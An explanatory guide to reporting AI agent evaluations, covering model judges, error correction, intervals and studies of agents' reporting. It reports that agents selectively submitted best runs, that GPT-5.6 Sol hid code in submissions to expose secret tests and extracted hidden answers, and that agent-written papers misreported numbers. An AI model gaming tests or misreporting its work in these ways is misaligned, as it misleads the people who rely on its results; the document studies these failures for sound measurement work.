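Evaluators can reduce some of these biases by showing two answers in both orders and removing the names of the systems. Neither step helps if the judge can't tell good work from bad. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o marked papers that language models had written for a Polish legal exam. It had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but scored every paper higher than the examining committee had. It gave 90 points to Claude's paper and 85 to a much worse one by another model, Bielik. GPT-4o is an old model, so current judges may well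 do better.

Two other studies of legal exams suggest where model judges have the most trouble. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), models marking essays from the Thai bar exam agreed easily on the part of the marking scheme that follows fixed rules but disagreed on the part that needs interpretation. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, found the largest gaps between model judges and human markers where the human markers disagreed more with each other.

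Model judges may be least reliable on questions that need interpretation, which are the ones people most need them for. A single agreement figure for easy and hard questions can hide this, so it's better to report agreement separately for the questions that need interpretation. The report should also state how often experts agree with each other on those questions, since a judge can't agree with both experts when they disagree.

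### What to disclose about a judge

For the kernel project, the disclosure could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | Model B-4, default settings |
| Question and permitted verdicts | The full prompt; "ready" or "not ready", with no option for "can't tell" |
| Evidence the judge saw | Source code and emulator result, but no timing on a GPU |
| Calls | One per kernel, so nobody knows how consistent the verdicts are; no verdicts missing |
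| Agreement with reference labels | Of 50 earlier kernels that an expert labelled, the judge approved 23 of the 25 ready ones and rejected 15 of the 25 others |
| Ties to the system judged | Same developer as B-3, the model behind the second coding agent |
| Raw or corrected | Raw count |

The last entry follows *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), whose checklist also calls for an explanation of what any margin of error covers. The margin may reflect the choice of test items, the choice of labelled examples, or variation between repeated calls, and a reader can't tell which from its size.

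Readers need to know which model judged the runs because judges differ in strictness. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) had two judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, score the same 2,070 runs. Their completion scores ranked the runs similarly (a rank correlation of 0.887), but Qwen's average was 0.179 and Gemini's was 0.345. If one report used Qwen and the next used Gemini, a reader could mistake the change of judge for a near doubling in performance. The paper averages the two judges' scores and publishes the gap between them. It also withheld the systems' identities from the judges and, for some scores, checked that the tool calls and quotes the judges cited appeared in the run.

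Readers have reason to want a second judge when the judge is connected to a system it scores, although the connection doesn't prove bias. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as its main judge, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 came last. To check whether GPT-5.2 was unfair to Haiku, *FORCE-Bench* also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 score the same answers. Correcting for the difference between the judges would have raised Haiku's accuracy to only about 0.45, compared with 0.77 for the Finance Agent. Any favouritism by Opus would probably have helped Haiku, so the large remaining gap is fairly convincing evidence that Haiku performed worse than the Finance Agent.

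The list of evidence should include whether the judge saw the agent's own account of its work. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing an agent's stated reasoning can distort verdicts even when its actions stay the same. In a narrower test, Li randomly showed or withheld coding agents' final messages. Showing them did not lead to the predicted increase in false approvals. The effect may depend on what the agent writes.

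Repeated calls, like the eight labels per run in OverclaimBench, show only whether a judge is consistent. A report should also give the number of missing verdicts. During Li's study, one provider stopped returning verdicts from one of four judges. Li based the main analysis of coding agents on the other three and reported the fourth separately.

### Likely success and supported success

A judge's verdict also depends on the question in its prompt. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, measured how much this affects a comparison of two agents. They took 300 web tasks from AgentRewardBench that two agents had already attempted, one using Qwen2.5-VL-72B and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs were fixed, so any change in the scores had to come from the judging.

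The judges were Astra, Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Each received the goal, the full record of actions and reasoning, the web addresses, any errors, and the final screenshot. In some set-ups, they also received up to two earlier screenshots. They answered one of two questions:

- **Prediction:** did the agent succeed? If the record doesn't settle this, the judge has to choose the more likely outcome.
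- **Certification:** does the record support the conclusion that the agent completed the task? If it doesn't, the judge withholds approval, whether or not the agent may have succeeded.

Each judge answered each question twice per run, and Wang and colleagues averaged the answers. This is Claude's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

| Judge and screenshots | Prediction | Certification | Reduction (95% interval) |
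|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, final | 8.33 | 1.33 | 7.00 (3.67 to 10.50) |
| Astra, expanded | 7.00 | 3.33 | 3.67 (0.50 to 7.00) |
| Sonnet 4.5, final | 6.00 | 4.83 | 1.17 (−2.33 to 4.83) |
| Sonnet 4.5, expanded | 7.17 | 3.83 | 3.33 (0.17 to 6.67) |
| Kimi K2.5, final | 9.50 | 7.50 | 2.00 (−1.17 to 5.33) |

In the first row, the stricter question lowered Qwen's success rate from 18.33% to 13.17% and Claude's from 26.67% to 14.50%. Claude stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8.34 percentage points to 1.33, so a buyer choosing between the agents would see almost no advantage under the stricter question. Success rates still fell when Wang and colleagues reworded the instructions, so the original wording probably didn't cause the drop.

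The direction of the change is consistent, but its size depends heavily on the judge. The fall from 8.33 to 1.33 is the largest of the five, and two of the intervals include zero. The table shows no obvious favouritism by Sonnet 4.5 towards Claude, the agent based on an older Sonnet. With the final screenshot, Sonnet 4.5 gave Claude the smallest lead of the three judges under prediction and the middle lead under certification.

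A refusal to certify can mean that the agent failed or that the record is unclear. Wang and colleagues therefore ran Astra again with three possible verdicts:

| Astra's verdict | Claude's runs | Qwen's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Supported success | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| Supported failure | 62.5% | 74.3% |
| Unresolved | 23.2% | 12.7% |

Claude's lead in supported successes was again 1.33 points, compared with 8.17 under prediction in the same batch. But Claude also had fewer supported failures and nearly twice as many unresolved runs. Even if every supported verdict is right, the true difference could be anywhere from an 11.4-point lead for Qwen to a 24.5-point lead for Claude, depending on how the unresolved runs turned out. A reader who saw only the supported success rates, 13.0% for Qwen and 14.3% for Claude, would conclude that the agents were about equally good, which these results don't establish.

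The certification question is not necessarily more accurate than the prediction question just because it is stricter. Claude's true lead was 10.67 points according to the expert labels, close to the figure from prediction, but 0.67 points according to the benchmarks' own automatic scores, close to the figure from certification. A writer has to decide which kind of success the claim is about before choosing the question.

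Some verdicts changed when Wang and colleagues supplied missing evidence. In one task, the agent had to select the product in the second row and second column of a page. Qwen clicked the wrong position and Claude the right one, but the record didn't show where each product was. Astra approved both runs when asked the prediction question and neither when asked the certification question. After the researchers added the page layout, Astra approved only Claude's run, whichever question it was asked.

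In another task, the agent had to buy a "Development Laptop (PC)", but the order confirmation named a Dell XPS 13. Under prediction, Astra judged that Qwen had bought the wrong product and approved only Claude's purchase. An archived product page showed that both names referred to the same laptop, and adding the page removed Claude's lead.

The researchers found relevant archived details for 52 of the 59 runs behind the change in Astra's scores. Evaluators who want to let others check a disputed verdict should therefore save the details that link the task to what the agent did, because a longer record without them may not help.

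### Correcting a single rate

Reference labels let a writer estimate how many kernels are really ready. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of ready kernels it approves, and its specificity, which is the share of unready kernels it rejects.

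The judge's approvals include ready kernels that it recognised and unready ones that it let through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the kernel project:

1. The observed rate is 30/40 = 0.75.
2. Sensitivity is 23/25 = 0.92, and specificity is 15/25 = 0.60.
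3. The numerator is 0.75 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.35.
4. The denominator is 0.92 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.52.
5. The estimated true rate is 0.35/0.52, or about 0.67.

That is about 27 ready kernels out of 40. As a check, a judge with these error rates would approve about 25 of those 27 and 5 of the other 13, or 30 in total.

The estimate is uncertain because there are only 40 kernels and the two figures about the judge come from 25 labelled kernels each. Lee and colleagues combine these sources in one variance:

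variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of kernels judged and *θ* the corrected rate. Specificity is *q*₀, estimated from *m*₀ unready kernels, and sensitivity is *q*₁, estimated from *m*₁ ready ones. The three terms in the brackets are 0.00469, 0.00103 and 0.00133, and they add up to 0.00705. Dividing by 0.52² gives a variance of 0.0261 and a standard error of 0.161. The 95% interval is 0.67 ± 1.96 × 0.161, or roughly 0.36 to 0.99.

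For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. It gives an interval of about 0.32 to 1.00. Both intervals treat the 40 kernels as a sample of what the agent system produces. The first method gives about 0.39 to 0.95 for the share of these 40 kernels alone.

Reporting such a wide interval is better than ignoring the judge's errors. If the team treated the judge as perfect, it would report 75% with an interval of about 62% to 88%, which describes how often the judge approves kernels, not how many are ready. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of an imperfect judge, intervals calculated this way almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

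The correction has several assumptions, which belong next to the result:

- The judge errs at the same rates on the new kernels as on the 50 labelled ones. This matters most. The share of ready kernels can differ between the two sets, but the judge must be equally good at recognising ready and unready ones. If it approved 60% of the unready new kernels and not 40%, the same 30 approvals would imply a true rate of only 47%.
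- The expert's labels are correct.
- The labelled kernels are representative of ready and unready kernels, and the judge's errors on different kernels are independent.
- Sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. Otherwise the judge does no better than chance, and the formula is useless.

An expert with time to label 50 old kernels could have reviewed the 40 new ones instead, and the team would have needed no correction. Judges make more sense when there are thousands of items, though direct labelling can still be the better use of an expert's time. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before a corrected judge can give a more precise estimate than the same number of expert labels on the new items. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers, was accurate enough,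 but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Correcting a comparison

Correcting each agent's rate separately can make the difference between them less accurate. Wang and colleagues found a case of this when they applied the same correction to Astra's certification verdicts. They estimated error rates for each agent from a separate set of tasks and compared the results with the benchmarks' automatic scores:

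| Error in percentage points | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's rate | −6.50 | −1.52 |
| Claude's rate | −5.83 | +5.37 |
| Claude's lead | +0.67 | +6.89 |

Before the correction, the judge underestimated both agents' rates by similar amounts, so the errors almost cancelled in the lead, the difference between the two rates. The correction brought both rates closer to the truth but left one too low and the other too high, so the error in the lead grew from 0.67 to 6.89 points. In other set-ups the correction improved both the rates and the lead, so a writer can't assume that it will improve or worsen the lead.

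Wang and colleagues recommend estimating the lead directly. An expert labels both agents' runs on a random sample of tasks, and the judge's verdicts on all tasks then adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Their estimator is

*μ̂* = *Ȳ*ₛ + *β̂*(*Z̄* − *Z̄*ₛ).

- *μ̂* is the estimated lead over all 300 tasks.
- *S*, the subscript, stands for the random sample, here 50 tasks.
- *Y* is the difference between the two agents' reference labels on a task. It is 1 if only Claude succeeded, −1 if only Qwen did, and 0 otherwise. *Ȳ*ₛ is its average over the sample.
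- *Z* is the same difference according to the judge. *Z̄*ₛ is its average over the sample, and *Z̄* is its average over all 300 tasks.
- *β̂* is the weight given to the judge. It is the slope of a regression of *Y* on *Z* within the 50 labelled tasks, so it is close to zero if the judge's verdicts have little to do with the expert's.

Suppose the expert's labels put Claude 14 points ahead in the sample. The judge's labels put it 12 points ahead there but only 8 points ahead over all 300 tasks, which suggests that the sample favours Claude. If *β̂* is 0.5, the estimate is 14 + 0.5 × (8 − 12) = 12 points. If the judge exaggerated Claude's lead by the same amount on every task, the estimate would not change, because the exaggeration would appear in both *Z̄* and *Z̄*ₛ and cancel.

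Wang and colleagues drew many samples of 50 tasks and compared each sample's estimate of the lead with the lead calculated from all the expert labels. Using the judge cut the mean squared error by 16.9% to 36.9% across ten set-ups, which made the estimates about as precise as labelling 58 to 72 tasks without a judge. The 95% intervals identified the right leader in 48% to 62% of samples, compared with 41% for the expert labels alone. Even with the judge, 50 pairs of labels were often too few to show which agent was better, although the lead was more than 10 points.

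The benefit may be smaller for developers comparing a new version of an agent with the old one. Li studied 20 such pairs of coding agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that a similar method, with 80 labelled tasks, narrowed the intervals by only 5%. Two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there are fewer differences that the judge's verdicts can help estimate.

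Reusing a judge's error rates from the old version would save labels, but in Li's study it raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it magnifies any change in the judge's behaviour. With the kernel judge's divisor of 0.52, a change that shifts approvals by 5 points produces an error of nearly 10 points. The division also magnifies chance errors in the estimated rates, and this probably explains some of the increase.

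Li found that judges approved more failed patches from more capable agents. The study counts these approvals as errors because the patches failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but some of those tests reject correct work. A more capable agent is more likely to write a correct fix that a faulty test rejects, and a judge is right to approve it. The finding could therefore be due to faulty tests as well as to better agents making more convincing mistakes. Li treats the tests as a reference standard, not as the truth, and an independent human review of the patches is still to come.

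### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack, and used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the measured work reached AL5.

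Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings, so the 26% figure is a model judgement, and the judge is about as closely tied to the system being judged as possible. A precise summary would be that Anthropic's models rated 26% of the work as led by Claude under human supervision.

News coverage was less precise. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "drives" this share of the work and collaborates with staff on about 90% of it. According to Mint, the figure of more than 90% includes the work that Claude leads, which would leave roughly two-thirds for collaboration alone.

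A lenient judge can't easily explain the whole rise. If the same judge, with the same prompt and kind of records, rated less than 1% of February's work as AL4, it wrongly gave that rating to at most about 1% of the work below that level. For leniency to explain the whole rise, the judge's errors must have become far more common by August. That is possible, since Li found that a fixed judge's errors change with the agent whose work it assesses. Work logs may also have changed as agents took over more of the writing, and a record can omit the conversation in which a person solved the hard part.

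The index also doesn't measure how much research has sped up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That conclusion is compatible with the 26%, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work without leading the most important parts.

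Reference labels would add more credibility to the index than a second model's ratings. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could draw a random sample of August's tasks, interview the people involved, and assign levels without seeing the models' ratings. Anthropic could then publish its judge's sensitivity and specificity for "leads", along with the share of tasks at that level, corrected for the judge's errors, and its uncertainty interval.

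## Reporting measured results

The emulator shows whether a particular set of kernels matches the reference, but only repeated runs can show how many the agent system would get right if it did the job again.

Suppose the kernel team runs its agents five more times from an empty folder, and the engineer neither edits code nor gives hints. To present the outcome as a measured result, the report needs six entries:

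| Item | In the kernel project |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Kernels per run whose output matches the reference in the emulator, within the stated tolerance |
| Tasks | The same 40 kernels in every run |
| Number of runs | Five |
| Configuration | Exact model version for each of the four agents, harness 2.1, emulator 3.1 |
| Excluded runs | None; the team had agreed to exclude a run only for a machine fault |
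| Result and interval | Mean of 33 kernels, 95% interval 30.5 to 35.5 |

### The interval over five runs

The five runs produce 32, 31, 36, 34 and 32 matching kernels. The interval takes four steps:

1. The mean is 165/5 = 33.
2. The runs differ from the mean by −1, −2, 3, 1 and −1. The squares of these add up to 16. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of runs) gives a variance of 4, so the standard deviation is 2.
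3. The standard error of the mean is 2/√5 = 0.894.
4. For five runs, the 95% multiplier from the *t* distribution is 2.776. The margin is 2.776 × 0.894 = 2.5, so the interval runs from 30.5 to 35.5.

The more familiar multiplier of 1.96 would give 31.2 to 34.8, which is too narrow because five runs give only a rough idea of how much runs vary. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they would not be if the agents in the second run could read files left over from the first.

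The third run, with 36 matches, lies outside the interval. This can happen because the interval describes the average over many runs, and single runs vary more than their average does. Listing all five counts takes one line and lets readers see both the average and the variation between runs.

A good headline result for the agent system is "an average of 33 of 40 over five unaided runs (95% interval 30.5 to 35.5)", because a manager can plan from it. "36 of 40" correctly describes the kernels that the original project delivered, but it is a poor headline because it comes from a single project and the engineer rewrote four of those kernels. The third unaided run also produced 36, but it was the best of the five.

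### Uncertainty about other kernels

The interval from 30.5 to 35.5 applies to these 40 kernels. The manager may care more about the next 40, which could be easier or harder. To estimate that, the team has to look at how results vary between kernels as well as between runs. Suppose the five runs break down like this:

| Number of kernels | Runs in which each one matched |
|---|---|
| 25 | 5 of 5 |
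| 4 | 4 of 5 |
| 8 | 3 of 5 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 |

The average success rate is again 82.5%. The 40 kernels' success rates have a standard deviation of 0.287, so the standard error is 0.287/√40 = 0.045. With a multiplier of 2.02 for 40 kernels, the 95% interval is about 73% to 92%, or 29 to 37 kernels out of 40.

That interval describes the average success rate on kernels of this kind. The number of successes in one run on a new batch is even less certain, because batches differ in how many hard kernels they contain and results vary by chance between runs. Allowing for both gives a range of roughly 27 to 39 successes.

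Treating the five runs as 200 separate attempts gives an interval of 77% to 88%, which is too narrow because the same three hard kernels account for 15 of the 35 failures. A hundred runs would shrink the margin for these 40 kernels to less than half a kernel either way, but the margin for other kernels would fall only from about nine percentage points to eight. For anyone who wants to know about other kernels, testing more kernels is a better use of the money than adding runs.

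Both calculations for new kernels assume that the next batch resembles the first. If the next batch is for a different kind of program, neither interval is much use for predicting its results.

### Excluded runs and changed settings

Suppose a sixth run had stopped with 12 matching kernels because the disk was full. The mean stays at 33 if the team leaves that run out, but counting it lowers the mean to 29.5 and widens the interval to between 20 and 39. Leaving it out is reasonable when measuring how well the agents write kernels, but less so when measuring how often the whole system finishes a job, particularly if the agents filled the disk.

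The team should write the rule for excluding runs before the runs start, and base it on the cause of a failure rather than the score. Otherwise it is easy to exclude bad runs for technical faults without looking for such faults in good runs. The report should give the number of excluded runs and the reason for each.

Missing tasks need the same treatment. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which covers an analysis by Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when testing o3 and o4-mini. A reader who knows this can work out how much the missing problems could change the score. A score of 70% on the 477 would become 67% on the full set if the model failed all 23 missing problems, and 71% if it solved them all.

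An interval over runs also leaves out the effect of anything that stayed the same in every run. Epoch AI found that switching the harness alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The provider, the company that hosts the model, can matter even more. According to The Decoder, the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on a set of science questions through some providers and below 40% through others. Epoch AI traced such gaps to faults like truncated replies and token limits lower than advertised. Scores from five runs through a faulty provider could agree closely and still be far too low, so the configuration entry should include the provider.

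### Reporting only the best run

A team that reports only its best run can raise its result without improving its agents, by running them more times. If kernel counts follow a bell curve with a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 2, the best of five runs will average about 35.3 and the best of 20 about 36.7.

Agents also report results selectively. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's study of whether agents can automate AI research. The agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. After the evaluation removed selection outside the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained.

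Selective reporting misleads by leaving out runs, and it is hard to catch by checking the reported numbers because each one came from a real run. A report should give the number of runs, including abandoned ones, and all their results. If a team wants to select the best-scoring version, it can run that version again and report the new score, which is not biased by the selection.

Choosing the best run is sensible for delivery. If the team ships the kernels from the third run, its customers get 36 that match, but the estimate for the system's next run is still 33.

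### METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

A scoring rule can change a result far more than chance does. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that included its 50% time horizon. This is the length of the tasks an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. It doesn't measure how long the agent can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

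Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR had to decide how to score those attempts, and it published the result of each choice:

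| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three rows use the same runs. The upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work, so the data set hardly any upper limit. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. There were few long tasks to begin with, since only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

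None of the three rules is neutral:

- Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants working software, since a program that tricks its tests is no use to anyone. It may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.
- Counting it as success measures how well the model gets a pass by any means. That could interest someone worried about sabotage, but it reveals little about programming skill.
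- Leaving it out seems like a compromise, but the remaining tasks are the ones on which Sol didn't cheat, and they may be unusually easy or hard to cheat on.

METR does not describe any of the values as a robust measurement. It instead based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. It also warned that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate is specific to the configuration tested.

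This is a good example to copy, because a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know that another defensible rule gives a value six times as high. The post would be more useful if it also gave the share of attempts that involved cheating.

The kernel team also needs such a rule. Suppose 34 of 40 kernels match in a later run, but three of those only return stored answers. The score is 31 of 40 (78%) if those three count as failures, 34 of 40 (85%) if they count as successes, and 31 of 37 (84%) if the team leaves them out. The first score is the right headline for a report on working kernels, with the three stored answers mentioned beside it.

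### A benchmark of agent-written papers

A report can follow all these rules and still attach a number to the wrong run. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often agents do this, from a benchmark in which they write scientific papers. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-up research to 15 of their own papers, in fields including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction, and the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. It then ran its own experiments, without a time limit, and wrote a paper.

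Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times on integrity, completeness, and whether the work met the scientist's standard. No paper passed all three. Only 21 passed the integrity audit: 11 of the 15 papers by Astra itself, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5.

A paper failed the audit if it failed any single item, so Opus 5.5 failed on 11 of its 15 papers even though it passed about 90% of the items on average. Lee and colleagues describe the 114 failing papers as not honest. They say the most common reasons include claims of work that the agent never did and numbers that contradict the records.

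Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through the judge's verdicts on 2,376 integrity items one by one and found that 469 had failed. Items that compare the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, and items on whether numbers can be traced failed 38% of the time. Items that look for outright cheating, such as results written directly into the code, failed 1% of the time or less. In one typical failure, the paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. In another, an agent reported ten repetitions but had run only nine.

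Those statements are false and will mislead readers who rely on them. But readers could easily take "114 of 135 papers failed an integrity audit" to mean that agents made up 114 studies, which these items don't support.

### A second judge

The count of 21 is also a model's judgement, and that model wrote some of the papers. The count seems precise because the judge's four verdicts agreed on 90% of the items. To find out how much the results depended on the choice of judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same prompt, rubric and grading code, but in a different harness.

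Astra passed 6 of the 30 papers on integrity, and Opus 5.5 passed 12. Opus 5.5 approved seven papers that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had approved. If the two judges were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the doubling is weak evidence that Opus 5.5 is more lenient. The results on individual items are stronger evidence, because Opus 5.5's failure rate per paper was 5.4 percentage points lower, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

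Both judges put OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last, so Astra's top place probably isn't just due to favouritism towards its own work. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, whose failure rate fell from 16.7% to 8.1%. OpenAI's fell by fewer percentage points, from 3.5% to 1.3%, but by a larger proportion. The test's 30 papers are too few to show whether a judge favours its own company's agents.

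Nobody has established which judge's verdicts are closer to a human expert's, so the pass rate should be reported with the judge's name and harness until it can be corrected using expert labels.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked individual numbers by hand. They sampled 256 from 18 papers and looked for the source of each in the files that the agent had left behind. The annotators could choose from four labels:

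| Label | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| Not found | No file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

That leaves 211 real claims, of which 53 had no proper support. In 47 of the 53, the value was in the files but belonged to something else. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to confirm. After correcting for this, the share of unsupported numbers that came from the wrong source was 81%, or about four in five. Some examples:

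| What the paper reports | What the files contain |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The same measure for the baseline it should beat |
| An average over three repetitions | The value from one repetition |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

The obvious automatic check is to search the files for the reported value. In the two parts of the sample, that search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because a number from the wrong run is still in the files and because the files are so large that many values occur by chance. When the researchers deliberately made numbers wrong by shifting them slightly, the search still found about 88% of the altered values.

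That last result weakens the study's main conclusion, that agents mostly misplace real numbers and seldom invent them. If an agent had invented all 53 unsupported numbers and 88% of them matched something in the files by chance, annotators would have found about 47 there, which is how many they did find. The split of 47 to 6 therefore can't show on its own whether the numbers were misplaced or invented. The altered values were close to real results, though, so arbitrary inventions might match less often. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe only a few of the 47 as matches with unrelated lines such as timers, which favours their reading, and the baseline fidelity reported for the proposed method certainly looks like a mix-up.

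Nobody could find six of the values, but that does not prove that an agent invented them. An agent may have calculated a figure while writing and never saved it, or taken it from an earlier publication.

### A checker that uses context

To do better than a search, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. It works like this:

1. It extracts numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, together with the surrounding words. For a number in a table, these are the row label, column header and caption.
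2. It collects every number in the result files with its label, such as a column header or a line in a log. It ignores the agent's notes, code and draft text.
3. It finds the entries that round to the reported value.
4. It scores how well the words around the claim fit the label of each entry.
5. It repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are slightly different values in the same sentence. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

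The context score is

score = shared words / (√words in either × √words around the claim).

If a sentence has five relevant words and a file label has four, with three in common, there are six different words in all. The score is 3/(√6 × √5) = 0.55. The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

In one paper, an agent reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The best match was an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. It scored 0.38, no decoy scored as high, and the checker certified the claim. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for a model. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the claim. The annotators reached the same verdicts without seeing the checker's.

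The two tests catch different errors. The context score provides nearly all of the protection against numbers from the wrong source. The decoys don't improve that protection, but they cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker would certify from 18.9% to 1.3%.

The checker certified 85 claims, of which the annotators had labelled 78 traceable (92%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 97%). Like the interval from 200 kernel attempts, this one is probably too narrow, because it treats the claims as independent although many came from the same paper. The annotators were also two of the paper's authors, and when the first relabelled 20 early claims without seeing the original labels, every change was towards "wrong source". The true precision could therefore be a little lower, but it is still far better than that of a search, which was right about 76% of the time only because most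 of the sampled numbers were traceable.

### Unverified numbers are often true

The checker certifies only about 23% of real claims. The annotators found a proper source for 80 of the 126 labelled claims that it didn't certify, so a reader who treated "not certified" as "false" would have been wrong about most of them.

The checker misses correct numbers for ordinary reasons. A sentence that reports several results matches any one label less closely, because only some of its words relate to that label. In a dense table of similar results, the decoys can score as well as the true value. A log line with a vague label also often outranks the right entry.

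A language model can help with the claims the checker cannot certify. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the annotators saw. It recognised 95% of the traceable claims but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Among claims not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable. It makes sense to let the checker certify what it can, use a model to sort the rest, and send the doubtful cases to a person.

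Low certification rates are still somewhat informative. Across 99 papers, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers and 63% in Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. It certified 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, although Astra had rated Opus 5.5's integrity highly. The judge had only two or three items per paper on whether numbers could be traced, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that it may have checked headline figures that were right and not checked the rest.

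Astra's lead may partly reflect its writing style, because sentences with fewer numbers are easier to certify. The checker finished only four of Astra's papers, and they averaged 28 checkable numbers each, compared with an average of 147 across all 99 papers.

Certification confirms only that a recorded result supports the reported number. Even with perfect matching, the experiment behind that result may still be flawed.

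### Recording the source of each number

The kernel team couldn't rely on this checker, because it skips whole numbers and most of the team's results are counts. A search would be no help either. The number 36 has three different meanings in the project:

| Value | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Delivered kernels that match, including the engineer's four | Emulator results for the delivered version |
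| 36 | Delivered kernels whose final version an agent wrote, including four that don't match | Provenance record |
| 36 | Matching kernels in the best unaided run | Emulator results for run 3 |

A hurried writer can easily attach a correct number to the wrong run or quantity. To prevent this, the harness can give each run an identifier and save its results under labels that name the quantity, such as "run3_matching_kernels". A script should then insert the numbers from those files into the report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that this would have prevented most of the misattribution they saw, though they didn't test it. A script can still point to the wrong file, but a reviewer can check one script much faster than a hundred typed numbers.

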